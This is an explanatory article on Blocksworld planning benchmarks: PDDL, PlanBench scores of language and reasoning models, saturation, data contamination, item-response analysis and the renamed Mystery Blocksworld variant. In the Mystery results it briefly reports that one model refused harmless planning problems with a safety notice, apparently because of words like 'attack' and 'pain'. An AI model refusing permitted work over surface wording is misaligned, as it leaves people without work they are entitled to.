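# Saturated planning benchmarks: what Blocksworld scores still tell us about reasoning models, and how to build better tests

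## Blocksworld, planning tasks and what benchmark scores measure

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find sequences of actions that lead from a given situation to a desired one. Its standard example is Blocksworld. Some blocks stand on a table, singly or in towers, and a robot hand that holds one block at a time must rearrange them into different towers. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, acknowledge that the problem has little practical significance. They attribute its popularity in planning research since the 1960s to its clarity, since researchers can prove theorems and run clean experiments on such a simple problem.

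Since 2022, researchers have also used Blocksworld to test whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can plan. The usual test set is *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), and the strongest models now solve its Blocksworld problems almost without error. Whether a near-perfect score shows that a model can plan depends on what solving the problems requires and on what was in the model's training data.

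### A planning task

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a classical planning task as a tuple ⟨S, s₀, S_G, A, f, c⟩, where

- S is a finite set of states;
- s₀ ∈ S is the initial state;
- S_G ⊆ S is the set of goal states;
- A is a set of actions, of which only the subset A(s) is applicable in state s;
- f is the transition function: taking action a in state s leads to the state f(a, s);
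- c gives each action a cost c(a, s) of zero or more.

A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that passes through states s₁, …, sₙ. Each action must be applicable where it occurs, so aᵢ ∈ A(sᵢ₋₁) and sᵢ = f(aᵢ, sᵢ₋₁), and the last state sₙ must be a goal state. For simplicity, classical planning assumes that the planner knows the initial state completely and that each action has exactly one possible outcome and takes no time.

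In Blocksworld, a state records what each block rests on and what, if anything, the hand holds. Listing every state quickly becomes impractical as blocks are added. With the hand empty, five blocks have 501 possible arrangements and ten blocks have nearly 59 million. Planning researchers therefore describe tasks compactly, and since 1998 most have used the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description has two parts. The domain defines what all problems of a kind have in common, most importantly the actions. The problem file defines one instance by giving its blocks, initial state and goal.

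Four actions are enough to define Blocksworld. The version below follows Chalmers' *4 Op-blocks world*, a widely copied domain file, with the variables renamed and comments added. Names that begin with a question mark stand for any block.

```
(:action pick-up        ; lift a block off the table
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?b) (ontable ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (handempty))
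               (not (clear ?b)) (not (ontable ?b))))

(:action put-down       ; set the held block on the table
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (holding ?b)
  :effect (and (ontable ?b) (clear ?b)
               (handempty) (not (holding ?b))))

(:action stack          ; set the held block on another block
  :parameters (?b ?under)
  :precondition (and (clear ?under) (holding ?b))
  :effect (and (on ?b ?under) (clear ?b) (handempty)
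               (not (clear ?under)) (not (holding ?b))))

(:action unstack        ; lift a block off another block
  :parameters (?b ?under)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?b) (on ?b ?under))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (clear ?under) (not (handempty))
               (not (clear ?b)) (not (on ?b ?under))))
```

The precondition lists the facts that must be true before the action. The effect lists the facts that the action makes true and, marked with "not", the facts it makes false. A block is clear when nothing rests on it and the hand is not holding it.

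### Three blocks, step by step

Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, give a small Blocksworld instance in which the task is to reverse a tower of three blocks. At the start, c is on b and b is on a. The goal is to have a on b and b on c.

```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (clear c) (on c b) (on b a) (ontable a) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on b c) (on a b)))
```

Six actions solve it.

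| Step | Action | Preconditions | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (unstack c b) | c on b, c clear, hand empty | hand holds c; b on a |
| 2 | (put-down c) | hand holds c | c on the table; b on a |
| 3 | (unstack b a) | b on a, b clear, hand empty | hand holds b; a and c on the table |
| 4 | (stack b c) | hand holds b, c clear | b on c; a on the table |
| 5 | (pick-up a) | a on the table, a clear, hand empty | hand holds a; b on c |
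| 6 | (stack a b) | hand holds a, b clear | a on b, b on c: goal reached |

Without step 2, the plan goes straight from (unstack c b) to (unstack b a). The second action is then not applicable, because the hand still holds c and the fact (handempty) is false. A person skimming the plan might miss this, since b is clear by then. A validator, a program that replays a plan fact by fact, stops at the second action and rejects the plan. It also rejects a plan that ends after step 4, because block a is never placed on b, even though every action is applicable.

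An error in the problem file can also make a plan fail the replay. The initial state on the UMBC slides omits the fact that block a is on the table. *Planning with PDDL* (Ewing and Greenwald, 2026) explains that PDDL treats any fact missing from the initial state as false, so a validator would reject step 5 of the slides' own plan. The listing above restores the missing fact.

VAL, the best-known validator, grew out of the third International Planning Competition, a recurring contest between planning programs, where it checked several thousand plans (Howey, Long and Fox, *VAL*, 2004). Checking a plan takes time polynomial in the size of the input. It needs no reference answer or human judgement, so any valid plan counts, including one that nobody had thought of. This is a large part of planning's appeal as a test for language models.

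### Any plan, or a shortest plan

Satisficing planning means finding any valid plan, though lower-cost plans are preferred. Optimal planning means finding a plan with the lowest total cost, or the fewest steps if every action costs the same. The six-step plan above is optimal because each of the three blocks has to move at least once and each move takes two actions. Setting b down on the table at step 4 and picking it up again would give an eight-step plan that is valid but not optimal. Most tests of language models are satisficing. They report coverage, the number of instances for which the model produced a valid plan, so the six-step and eight-step plans would score the same.

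For satisficing Blocksworld there is a rule that always works:

1. While any block sits on another block, unstack a clear one and put it on the table.
2. Build the goal towers from the bottom up, picking up each block and stacking it on the one that belongs beneath it.

Neither stage can get stuck. Every tower has a clear block on top, so stage one can always continue until all the blocks are on the table. After that, the next block to place is always clear, and so is the top of the tower it goes on. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) shows that the rule needs at most 2m moves for m blocks, and that a program can write down the plan in time proportional to the size of the problem. A "move" in the paper covers both lifting a block and setting it down, so the bound is 4m in the four-action version. The rule involves no search, because it never compares alternatives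 or looks ahead.

The two-stage rule can be very wasteful. For example, if a tower of 100 blocks is correct except that the top block belongs on the table, two actions are enough, but the rule uses 394. Gupta and Nau give a better method, which moves a block straight to its final place whenever it can and never needs more than twice the minimum number of moves. Slaney and Thiebaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, later reduced the running time of near-optimal methods to linear, and their programs handled ten thousand blocks in a second on 1990s computers.

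Guaranteeing a plan with the fewest moves is harder. Suppose a sits on c and d sits on e, and the goal is to have a on e and d on c. Neither block can go directly to its place because the other is in the way, so one has to go on the table first, which adds a move. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. A single deadlock is easy to resolve, but in a large instance many of them overlap, and moving one well-chosen block to the table may resolve several at once. Picking the fewest such blocks is as hard as a known graph problem, removing the fewest arrows from a network so that no cycle remains. Gupta and Nau used this to prove that deciding whether a plan of at most L moves exists is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every instance. Slaney and Thiébaux's program can find optimal plans for up to about 150 blocks.

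Requiring optimal plans also makes checking harder. A validator can confirm that a plan works, but confirming that it is optimal means showing that no shorter plan exists. Katz and colleagues note that this problem is PSPACE-complete for classical planning in general, which is believed to make it even harder than problems in NP. A test of optimal planning therefore needs reference lengths from a planner that guarantees optimality.

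A satisficing Blocksworld score is therefore limited evidence of general planning ability. A solver that applies the two-stage rule without error will solve every instance, whatever its size, but may fail in a domain where some actions are irreversible or resources run out. Katz and colleagues call a rule that solves every problem in a domain without search a "generalized policy", and they warn against extending results from domains that have one to planning as a whole. Accurate execution over hundreds of steps is still an achievement for a language model, since it has to keep track of every block, but it is a narrower achievement than planning.

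### Reasoning models

Most of what follows concerns reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Older language models typically began the plan in the first line of their reply and had little chance to take back a bad step. A reasoning model can draft a plan, replay it, find a violated precondition and start again, sometimes over tens of thousands of words. Examples include DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some developers let users read the chain, which gives researchers a partial view of how the model reached its answer. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) read the chains that Gemini produced on Blocksworld and found that it often used the two-stage rule of moving every block onto the table and then building the towers. It did so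 even where part of a goal tower was already standing.

### Saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and it is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models' scores cluster at a low level, the paper calls this stagnation.

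They also offer an index of how tightly the top scores bunch. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of test problems. Then

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ],  R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,  index = exp(−R²).

On a test of 600 problems where the best model scores 99% and the fifth 98%, the index is about 0.92, which Akhtar and colleagues label very high saturation. If the fifth model scored 85%, the index would be 0.03. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately divide by √n instead of the textbook n to keep very large test sets from dominating the comparison, but this also makes high saturation readings more likely. Dividing by n would lower the index for 99% against 98% from 0.92 to about 0.13, which is labelled low saturation, even though the one-point gap is only 1.4 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96 for telling two scores apart.

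Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the sample, 29 had high or very high saturation. This can be a good sign. If a test measures what it should, near-perfect scores mean that the models have mastered the task and need a harder one.

### Contamination, and four things that can leak

Contamination, or leakage, means that a model's training data contains test problems, their solutions or close variants. It is often mentioned alongside saturation, but the two are independent.

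A benchmark can saturate even if its test data never leaks. A short program that uses the two-stage rule will solve a thousand new, unpublished Blocksworld instances, and so will any model that applies the rule accurately. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, but only four of their 60 benchmarks had private data, so this evidence is weak.

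Test questions can also leak into a model's training data without the test becoming saturated. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) deliberately trained small open models on test questions and compared them with models trained without those questions. After Mistral-7B trained on some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, its accuracy on different MMLU questions rose from 40.6% to 47.5%, which is inflated but still far below the ceiling. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, training on the test questions themselves raised the same model's accuracy from 28.7% to 97.6%, so the leak alone made it appear to have mastered the test.

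For planning tests, it matters what has leaked. In the narrowest case, an instance leaks, meaning that the training data contained a test problem's initial state and goal. If the data also contained a valid plan for that problem, the solution has leaked too, and the model can recite it. The survey *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes exposure to test data with and without the answers, and ranks exposure with answers as more severe.

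Generating new instances is the natural remedy for both, and programs that do this exist for dozens of PDDL domains. It helps less with small problems. Katz and colleagues point out that a generator may produce instances that differ only in the names of the objects. With five blocks and a fully specified goal, only 2,111 instances are distinct apart from those names, so a large enough training set could contain most of them.

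A whole domain can also leak into training data, including its rules, predicates and PDDL file. *Text2World* (Hu et al., 2025) gave GPT-4 the first 20 tokens (word fragments) of a domain file, let it write the rest, and measured the share of ten-token stretches that nearly matched the original. The share averaged 0.47 for domains from earlier studies and 0.04 for the paper's own collection. Blocksworld is an extreme case. *ALPSBench*, a set of 24 new hand-written domains, reports in a footnote that chatbots now often reproduce the entire Blocksworld domain without being explicitly asked. A model that can do this hardly needs to read the rules in the prompt, and testing it on new instances of the same domain will not reveal whether it did.

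The leak of a solution procedure, a method that works for every instance, is the hardest kind of contamination to control. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) says that teaching materials and solution write-ups can contaminate a test when they preserve the structure of a problem. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that solution fragments and discussions can survive in training data after developers have removed every exact test question. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) offers some experimental support. It reports that for GPT-2 Large, a small model by present standards, training on material from the same domain often helped as much as training on the test data itself. Blocksworld's two-stage rule is a solution procedure of this kind, and it has been in print since at least 1992, in Gupta and Nau's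 article.

This last kind arguably isn't contamination if the score is only used to measure how well a model solves Blocksworld. A student who learns the two-stage rule from a textbook has learned to solve Blocksworld, and nobody would call it cheating. But knowing the rule does undermine the score as evidence that a model can work out plans in domains for which it has learned no such rule. Generating more or larger Blocksworld instances doesn't fix this, because the same rule solves them all.

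## PlanBench: 600 small Blocksworld problems and a score near the ceiling

Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University developed PlanBench in 2022. At the time, most claims that language models could plan rested on everyday common-sense tasks. The researchers objected that nobody could tell whether a model that did well on such tasks was planning or drawing on its general knowledge of the world. They also wanted to replace hand-picked examples of failure with problems that a program could generate and check.

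### Prompts, tasks and the 600 instances

For each domain, PlanBench combines a PDDL file, a generator of random problems and a set of templates that translate between PDDL and English. Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches for plans directly from PDDL, supplies reference plans, and VAL checks the language model's plans. A typical prompt explains the rules of Blocksworld in English, gives one problem with its solution and ends with an unsolved problem. A goal might be to have the orange block on top of the blue block. The model has to write one action per line so that a program can translate its answer back into PDDL. If the program cannot extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong.

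The main Blocksworld set has 600 instances with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. PlanBench also includes 285 instances of Logistics, which involves moving packages by truck and plane, as well as versions of both domains with the meaningful words replaced. Across all task types, there are about 26,250 prompts.

PlanBench has eight task types, and only the first two in the table below involve ordinary planning from scratch. The table gives the number of correct answers by GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT-3 in the original Blocksworld tests, out of 600 unless otherwise noted. Goal reformulation has three variants.

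| Task | What the model has to do | InstructGPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | find any valid plan | 41 | 206 |
| Cost-optimal planning | find a cheapest plan | 35 | 198 |
| Plan verification | judge a given plan and, if it fails, name the fault | 72 | 352 |
| Plan execution | give the state that a sequence of actions leads to | 4 | 191 |
| Replanning | find a new plan after an unexpected change | 40 | 289 |
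| Plan generalization | continue a pattern from an example plan | 49 of 500 | 141 of 500 |
| Plan reuse | solve a problem for which the first part of the example plan is enough | 102 | 392 |
| Goal reformulation, reordered | solve the example problem again with its goal facts in another order | 467 | 461 |
| Goal reformulation, shortened | solve it again with some goal facts left out | 467 | 522 |
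| Goal reformulation, extended | solve it again with the goal spelled out in full | 363 | 348 |

The execution task needs no search, since the prompt supplies the actions and the model only has to keep track of the blocks. GPT-4 still got only 191 of 600 right, so at least some of its trouble with planning came from failing to keep track of the blocks. The high scores on goal reformulation are much weaker evidence of planning ability, because a model can pass by copying the example plan word for word when the goal facts are only reordered or some are removed. InstructGPT-3 solved 467 instances in both of these variants but only 41 in ordinary plan generation, which suggests that it did a lot of copying.

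Most of GPT-4's failed plans were not close to correct. Valmeekam and colleagues replayed its plans under more forgiving rules that allowed any action at any time and kept actions from making any fact false. Many of the plans still did not reach the goal. GPT-4 also did no better on problems with short solutions than on those with long ones.

### From a third of the problems to nearly all

The Arizona State group kept testing new models on one part of PlanBench, generating plans for the 600 small instances. People usually mean this test when they refer to a Blocksworld score on PlanBench. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the results up to September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had been out for a week.

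| Model | Solved, with one example in the prompt | Solved, without an example |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 143 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 | 241 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 |
| o1-mini | not tested | 340 |
| o1-preview | not tested | 587 |

GPT-4 solved about 35% of the problems. The best model before o1, Llama 3.1 405B, reached 62.6%, and o1-preview then reached 97.8%. The smaller o1-mini, also a reasoning model, did worse than Llama.

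Even these mid-range scores depended heavily on the prompt. With a solved example added, Llama solved 92 fewer problems and GPT-4 Turbo solved 103 fewer. By comparison, the best scores of Llama and Claude 3 Opus were only 20 problems apart. With one example in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have ranked first among the older models.

Most of the more recent results are on related test sets. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used four other parts of PlanBench: Logistics, Depots, and renamed versions of Blocksworld and Logistics. Gemini 3 Flash, without a planner, solved 97% of problems on average. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, with a standard deviation of 23 points across the four sets, so a small model of the same period could still be far below the ceiling on some of them.

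Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) report much lower figures in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*. They ran eight models on 100 instances from each of PlanBench's two Blocksworld suites between June and September 2026. On average, 56% of the plans were valid in the suite with three blocks and 30% in the suite with more. These averages combine four styles of prompt, and they mix frontier models such as GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with four small open models, so they don't show that performance has collapsed since o1-preview. Across the whole experiment, which also covered three other domains, about a third of the 16,000 expected plans were left out of the averages because the model returned nothing, ran out of time or wrote something that the software could not parse.

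In Satellite, one of those other domains, Armony and colleagues found that the three strongest models each produced valid plans 39% of the time, and the four small open models 2% or less. The style of prompt made an even larger difference. Averaged over all eight models, success was 57% with a PDDL prompt and 3% with an English prompt that contained no example. Such scores depend on the prompt, time limit and parser as well as the model. Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier models rival the best classical planners on larger, newly generated tasks, so these models should be able to solve the 600 small problems easily.

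### Larger problems, impossible problems and the bill

o1-preview's score of 97.8% did not show whether it had learned to solve Blocksworld problems in general or only very small ones. The September 2024 study therefore added 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. o1-preview solved 26 of them (23.6%), and most of those needed fewer than 28 steps.

The appendix prints one of o1-preview's answers in full. Six blocks start in a single tower, in the order a, c, e, f, b, d from bottom to top, and the goal is the tower e, f, a, c, b, d. o1-preview's plan has 22 actions and fails at the fourth, (stack b c), because c is still underneath e and nothing can be stacked on it. The two-stage rule from the previous section, which needs no search, solves the problem in the minimum of 20 actions by moving five blocks to the table and then five onto the new tower.

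The two sets differed in format as well as size. The 600 small problems were in English and the larger ones in PDDL, on which the older models had done worse. The early version of o1-preview also seemed to have a cap on how many reasoning tokens it could use, which may have lowered its score. The drop is too large to attribute to size alone, and neither the format nor the token cap can be dismissed.

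In a follow-up reported in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) connected o1-preview to a program that checked each plan and reported any errors to the model so it could try again. The combined system solved 98.2% of the 110 larger problems within seven rounds. Repetition alone probably doesn't explain this, because seven independent attempts with an average success rate of 23.6% would have solved at most about 85%. The model evidently used the feedback, but the researchers couldn't see how because OpenAI hid its reasoning.

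They also tried Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a small warehouse. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so a careless move may make the goal unreachable, which cannot happen in Blocksworld. Despite its near-perfect Blocksworld score, o1-preview solved only 12.7% of 55 Sokoban instances by itself and 43.6% with the checking program.

In another test in the September study, the researchers made 100 of the small instances impossible by adding a contradictory fact to each goal, for example requiring c to be on d while d is on c. o1-preview correctly answered that no plan exists in 27 cases. In 54 it wrote out a full, necessarily wrong plan, and in the remaining 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation. The researchers counted the empty plans as errors because an empty plan is correct only if the goal already holds. That may be too strict, because the prompt told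 the model to give only a sequence of actions, which left it hardly any other way to report that no plan existed. Counting the empty plans as correct would raise the score from 27%, but only to 46%. On the 600 solvable instances, o1-preview never called a problem impossible.

o1-preview took 40 seconds per small problem on average. Fast Downward, running on a personal computer, solved all 600 at 0.265 seconds each, about 150 times faster. Running o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and practically nothing for the planner. The researchers spent $1,897.55 on their o1 experiments in less than a week. Prices for a given level of performance have since fallen a great deal, but one difference remains: a planner's answer comes with a guarantee that it is correct, and a language model's answer needs checking. Someone who only wants Blocksworld plans has no reason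 to use a language model. The comparison matters for testing because reasoning models spend different amounts of time and money on different problems, and coverage alone hides this.

### What 587 out of 600 can distinguish

A benchmark score is an estimate of how often a model would succeed on problems of the same kind. If it succeeds on a fraction p of n problems, the standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For o1-preview this gives

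√(0.978 × 0.022 / 600) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 96.3% to 98.7%.

Suppose one model scores 98% and another 99%. The difference is six problems, or only 1.4 standard errors. Each model would have to attempt about 1,130 problems for the same gap to reach the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, and about 2,300 for the test to detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

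Since both models attempt the same 600 problems, a paired comparison, which uses only the problems that one model solves and the other does not, can sometimes do better. Say the weaker model fails 12 problems (a score of 98%) and the stronger one fails 6 (99%). If the weaker model also fails all six of the problems that the stronger one fails, six problems separate them, all in the stronger model's favour. Two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time, so the difference would count as significant. If the weaker model solves just one of the problems that the stronger one fails, the split is seven to one and the figure rises to 7%. If their failures do not overlap at all, it is 24%. The difference between 98% and 99% is therefore significant only if the weaker model fails every problem that the stronger one fails.

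The standard error is smaller near the ceiling than in the middle of the scale, where it would be 2.0 points for the same 600 problems. A score of 98% is therefore a more precise estimate of the success rate than a score of 50%, but it provides much less information about ability, and item response theory explains why.

Item response theory comes from educational testing. As the primer *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains, it estimates an underlying ability for each model along with a difficulty for each test item, and often also how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability

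p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The slope of this curve, dp/dθ, works out to p(1 − p). Where the slope is steep, a small gain in ability changes the result noticeably. The information that one item carries about θ is the squared slope divided by the variance of the result, which is also p(1 − p). So

information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

An item's information is 0.25 when the model has an even chance of solving it, and 0.021 when the chance is 97.8%. At 97.8%, each item is about twelve times less informative, so all 600 together carry as much information as 51 items the model has an even chance of solving. The formula treats the 600 problems as equally hard for the model. Some are surely harder than others, so the total is even lower.

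A gain in ability of 0.5 on the θ scale would let a model that had been solving half of the 600 problems solve about 73 more. If the model had already been solving 587, the same gain would add only about 5, which is within the noise.

o1-preview solved 23.6% of the 110 larger problems. By the same formula, these carry about 20 units of information about its ability, compared with about 13 for the 600 small ones. The harder set therefore measured its ability better with less than a fifth as many problems. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory on tests of biological knowledge and similarly found that many tasks were no longer informative, but a group of difficult ones still distinguished between models. The 600 small Blocksworld problems include far fewer difficult problems worth keeping, because o1-preview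 failed only 13 of them.

### Small differences that grow

A difference between 97% and 98% can matter a great deal on longer problems. If a model gets each step of a plan right with probability r, and the steps are independent, it completes a plan of n steps with probability rⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 16 steps | 40 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 97% | 92% | 14% |

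One of these models makes half as many mistakes as the other. They succeed about equally often on plans of 16 steps, the longest in the PlanBench set, but on plans of 1,000 steps the better model succeeds more than twice as often. A test made up of short plans therefore understates differences that would be clear on long tasks.

Real models do not make mistakes independently, as o1-preview's results show. Even if all 600 small problems had needed only two steps, a score of 97.8% would imply 98.9% accuracy per step, and the formula would then predict about 65% success on 40-step problems. More realistic plan lengths would make the prediction higher. o1-preview solved 23.6% of problems with 20 to 40 steps, far below these predictions. Part of the explanation is probably that problems with more blocks have more facts to keep track of, which makes each step harder.

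Dependence between steps can also help. A reasoning model can repair its draft before it answers, so a mistake in the draft need not ruin the plan. Mistakes also tend to cluster. A model that misreads the initial state may get ten steps wrong in one problem and none in the next, so it will complete more long plans than its average accuracy per step suggests. The table shows how small differences can grow, but it is not a reliable way to predict a score on long plans from a score on short ones.

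*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) points out that coverage on standard benchmarks also often hides limits in the quality of models' plans. PlanBench's cost-optimal task could reveal some of these limits using the same 600 instances, since two models that solve all of them may still differ in how often they find a shortest plan.

### The last thirteen failures

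If a few of a model's failures are caused by errors in the test, they hardly matter when the model fails 400 of 600 problems, but they make up a large share of the failures when it fails only 13.

o1-preview did not always follow the required answer format. The researchers therefore had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, translate its answers into PDDL, and a short Python program removed any stray symbols before the validator checked the result. A mistake at either stage could make a valid plan fail. GPT-4o-mini could also have silently corrected a bad plan while translating it. If six of the 13 failures had come from the conversion, o1-preview's real score would be 98.8%, and its rate of planning errors would be about half of what the published score implies.

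Ambiguous wording is another possible cause. In everyday English, a block at the top of a tower is arguably "on top of" every block below it. In PDDL, (on a c) holds only if a rests directly on c. o1-preview's answer to one of the impossible problems used the everyday sense, counting a as on c because a was on b and b was on c. The researchers then rewrote the impossible problems in PDDL to rule out such readings, but the 600 solvable problems stayed in English. A plan for one of those might also achieve the goal in the everyday sense and still fail validation.

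The usual remedy is to read each failure, which is feasible when there are 13. Without that step, a rise from 98% to 99% might come from better planning, better formatting or a more lenient parser.

### What the small set is still good for

A score near the ceiling rules out a much lower true success rate, provided the model works out its plans instead of recalling them. A model that could solve only 90% of such problems would reach 587 out of 600 less than once in a million attempts. But the problems have been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training. Valmeekam and colleagues warn that a score on a fixed test set is at best an upper bound on performance.

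Developers often change a model after release, for example by compressing it to make it cheaper to run, and the set can also help them catch regressions. If a model that used to solve 587 problems now solves 575, the drop is about two standard errors and worth investigating. Small problems with automatic checking suit this job because they are quick to run, and a high starting score is an advantage here.

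A third use is as a control for tests with renamed or much larger problems. Failure on those tests is informative only if the model can solve the ordinary small problems. For example, o1-preview scored 52.8% when the researchers replaced the vocabulary of the 600 problems with unrelated words, a result that would be hard to interpret without its 97.8% on the original versions.

PlanBench's problem generator has remained useful longer than its fixed test set. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a study of how to train models to correct their own mistakes, used it to produce 9,132 new Blocksworld tasks with 3 to 12 blocks. This use is closer to what PlanBench's developers intended, because they designed it as an extensible set of tools, with the 600 instances as just one part.

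### Why one database lists PlanBench as unsaturated

AIMS, a Stanford community that works on methods for measuring AI, publishes a large collection of test results that records each model's answer to each question separately. The collection's PlanBench entry reads "Saturation status: No". This label and the scores above can both be right despite the apparent contradiction, because they may refer to different problems or models.

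The entry covers 11,076 items, more than eighteen times the 600 small Blocksworld problems, and includes runs in which the model received feedback and tried again. Adding harder problems lowers the overall score. For example, o1-preview solved 587 of the 600 ordinary problems and 317 of their renamed versions, for an overall score of 904 out of 1,200, or 75%. The 2024 study contains the same apparent contradiction. Its abstract describes o1 as far from saturating PlanBench, while its conclusion describes o1 as nearly saturating the set of small Blocksworld problems.

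Whether a test is saturated also depends on which models are compared, because Akhtar and colleagues define saturation in terms of the best models in the comparison. If the comparison stops in August 2024, the best score on the 600 problems is 62.6%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The test no longer separates models that all score above 97%. The PlanBench entry has results for 42 models or model configurations. In AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* as a whole, 63% of the models with a known release date came out in 2024 or earlier, so older models may well dominate the PlanBench results too.

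AIMS does give the saturation status "Yes" to *ARC-AGI*, a well-known set of grid puzzles. PlanBench's single label covers both easy and hard subsets, but someone choosing a test for current reasoning models would need to know whether each subset is saturated.

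## Mystery Blocksworld: testing for leakage by renaming

A model can score well on Blocksworld by working out each plan from the rules or by drawing on material from its training data. Mystery Blocksworld, a part of PlanBench, is meant to distinguish the two. It keeps the same problems but gives every action and every kind of fact a new name unrelated to blocks. The renaming should lower the scores of models that rely on familiar wording, but not those of models that work from the rules.

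### What renaming changes

Here is the action that lifts a block off the table, first with its usual names and then with the Mystery names.

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?b) (ontable ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (handempty))
               (not (clear ?b)) (not (ontable ?b))))

(:action attack
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (harmony) (province ?b) (planet ?b))
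  :effect (and (pain ?b) (not (harmony))
               (not (province ?b)) (not (planet ?b))))
```

Of the other three actions, put-down becomes succumb, stack becomes overcome, and unstack becomes feast. "a is on b" becomes "a craves b". A later version, Randomized Mystery Blocksworld, uses random strings instead of English words, so pick-up becomes u64y1a9apusmslxb.

Each old name has exactly one new name, so every plan still works once its names are replaced. The six-step plan from the first section, which reverses a tower of three blocks, becomes (feast c b), (succumb c), (feast b a), (overcome b c), (attack a), (overcome a b). A classical planner treats names as arbitrary labels, so it does the same search before and after renaming. Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in the ordinary, Mystery and Randomized versions equally fast.

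### The scores of September 2024

No conventional model in the September 2024 study by Valmeekam and colleagues reached 5% on the 600 Mystery problems. GPT-4 did best, with 26 correct plans when the prompt included a solved example. Without an example, Llama 3.1 405B led with five, and most models solved none. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, solved 356 ordinary problems but no Mystery problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because it refused to answer and returned a safety notice flagging the request as possibly dangerous content. Words such as "attack" and "pain" probably triggered the refusal, so renaming can cause failures unrelated to planning.

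The researchers then gave GPT-4 a translation key explaining that "province" means that a block is clear, "harmony" means that the hand is empty, and so on for every term. The prompt suggested working in ordinary terms and translating the answer back. If the unfamiliar words had been the only obstacle, GPT-4 should have come close to its ordinary score of about 35%, but it reached only about 10%. Valmeekam and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 could not combine translating and planning, though it could do each separately. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4 usually starts its plan immediately, so it would have had to translate and plan at the same time with hardly any room for intermediate steps.

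OpenAI's first reasoning models did far better. o1-mini solved 115 Mystery problems, and o1-preview solved more than half.

| Version | Solved by o1-preview, of 600 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Blocksworld | 587 (97.8%) | 40 seconds |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 317 (52.8%) | 83 seconds |
| Randomized Mystery Blocksworld | 224 (37.3%) | 111 seconds |

The first renaming was public, so a model could have trained on plans that used "attack" and "succumb", which would inflate its Mystery score too. The researchers made the randomized version to rule this out by using fresh random strings as names.

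The drop from 52.8% to 37.3% is over five standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it. But the prompt format changed along with the names, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much the first renaming had leaked. The paper describes the new prompts as complete and unambiguous PDDL descriptions, although an example in its appendix is in English. Changing the prompt can have an effect of similar size. When the researchers added a solved example to the original Mystery prompt and left every name unchanged, o1-preview's score fell from 317 to 247, or by 12 percentage points. The new names may also have lowered the score because strings of 16 random characters are harder to copy and compare than short English words.

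The comparison between ordinary and Mystery Blocksworld has a milder form of the same problem. The ordinary English prompt explains the rules in prose, for example that one can only pick up a block if the hand is empty. The Mystery prompt lists the facts that must hold before each action and the facts that the action makes true or false. This difference in format may have affected the size of o1-preview's 45-point drop, but it's not obvious whether it made the drop larger or smaller, since the Mystery prompt is more explicit.

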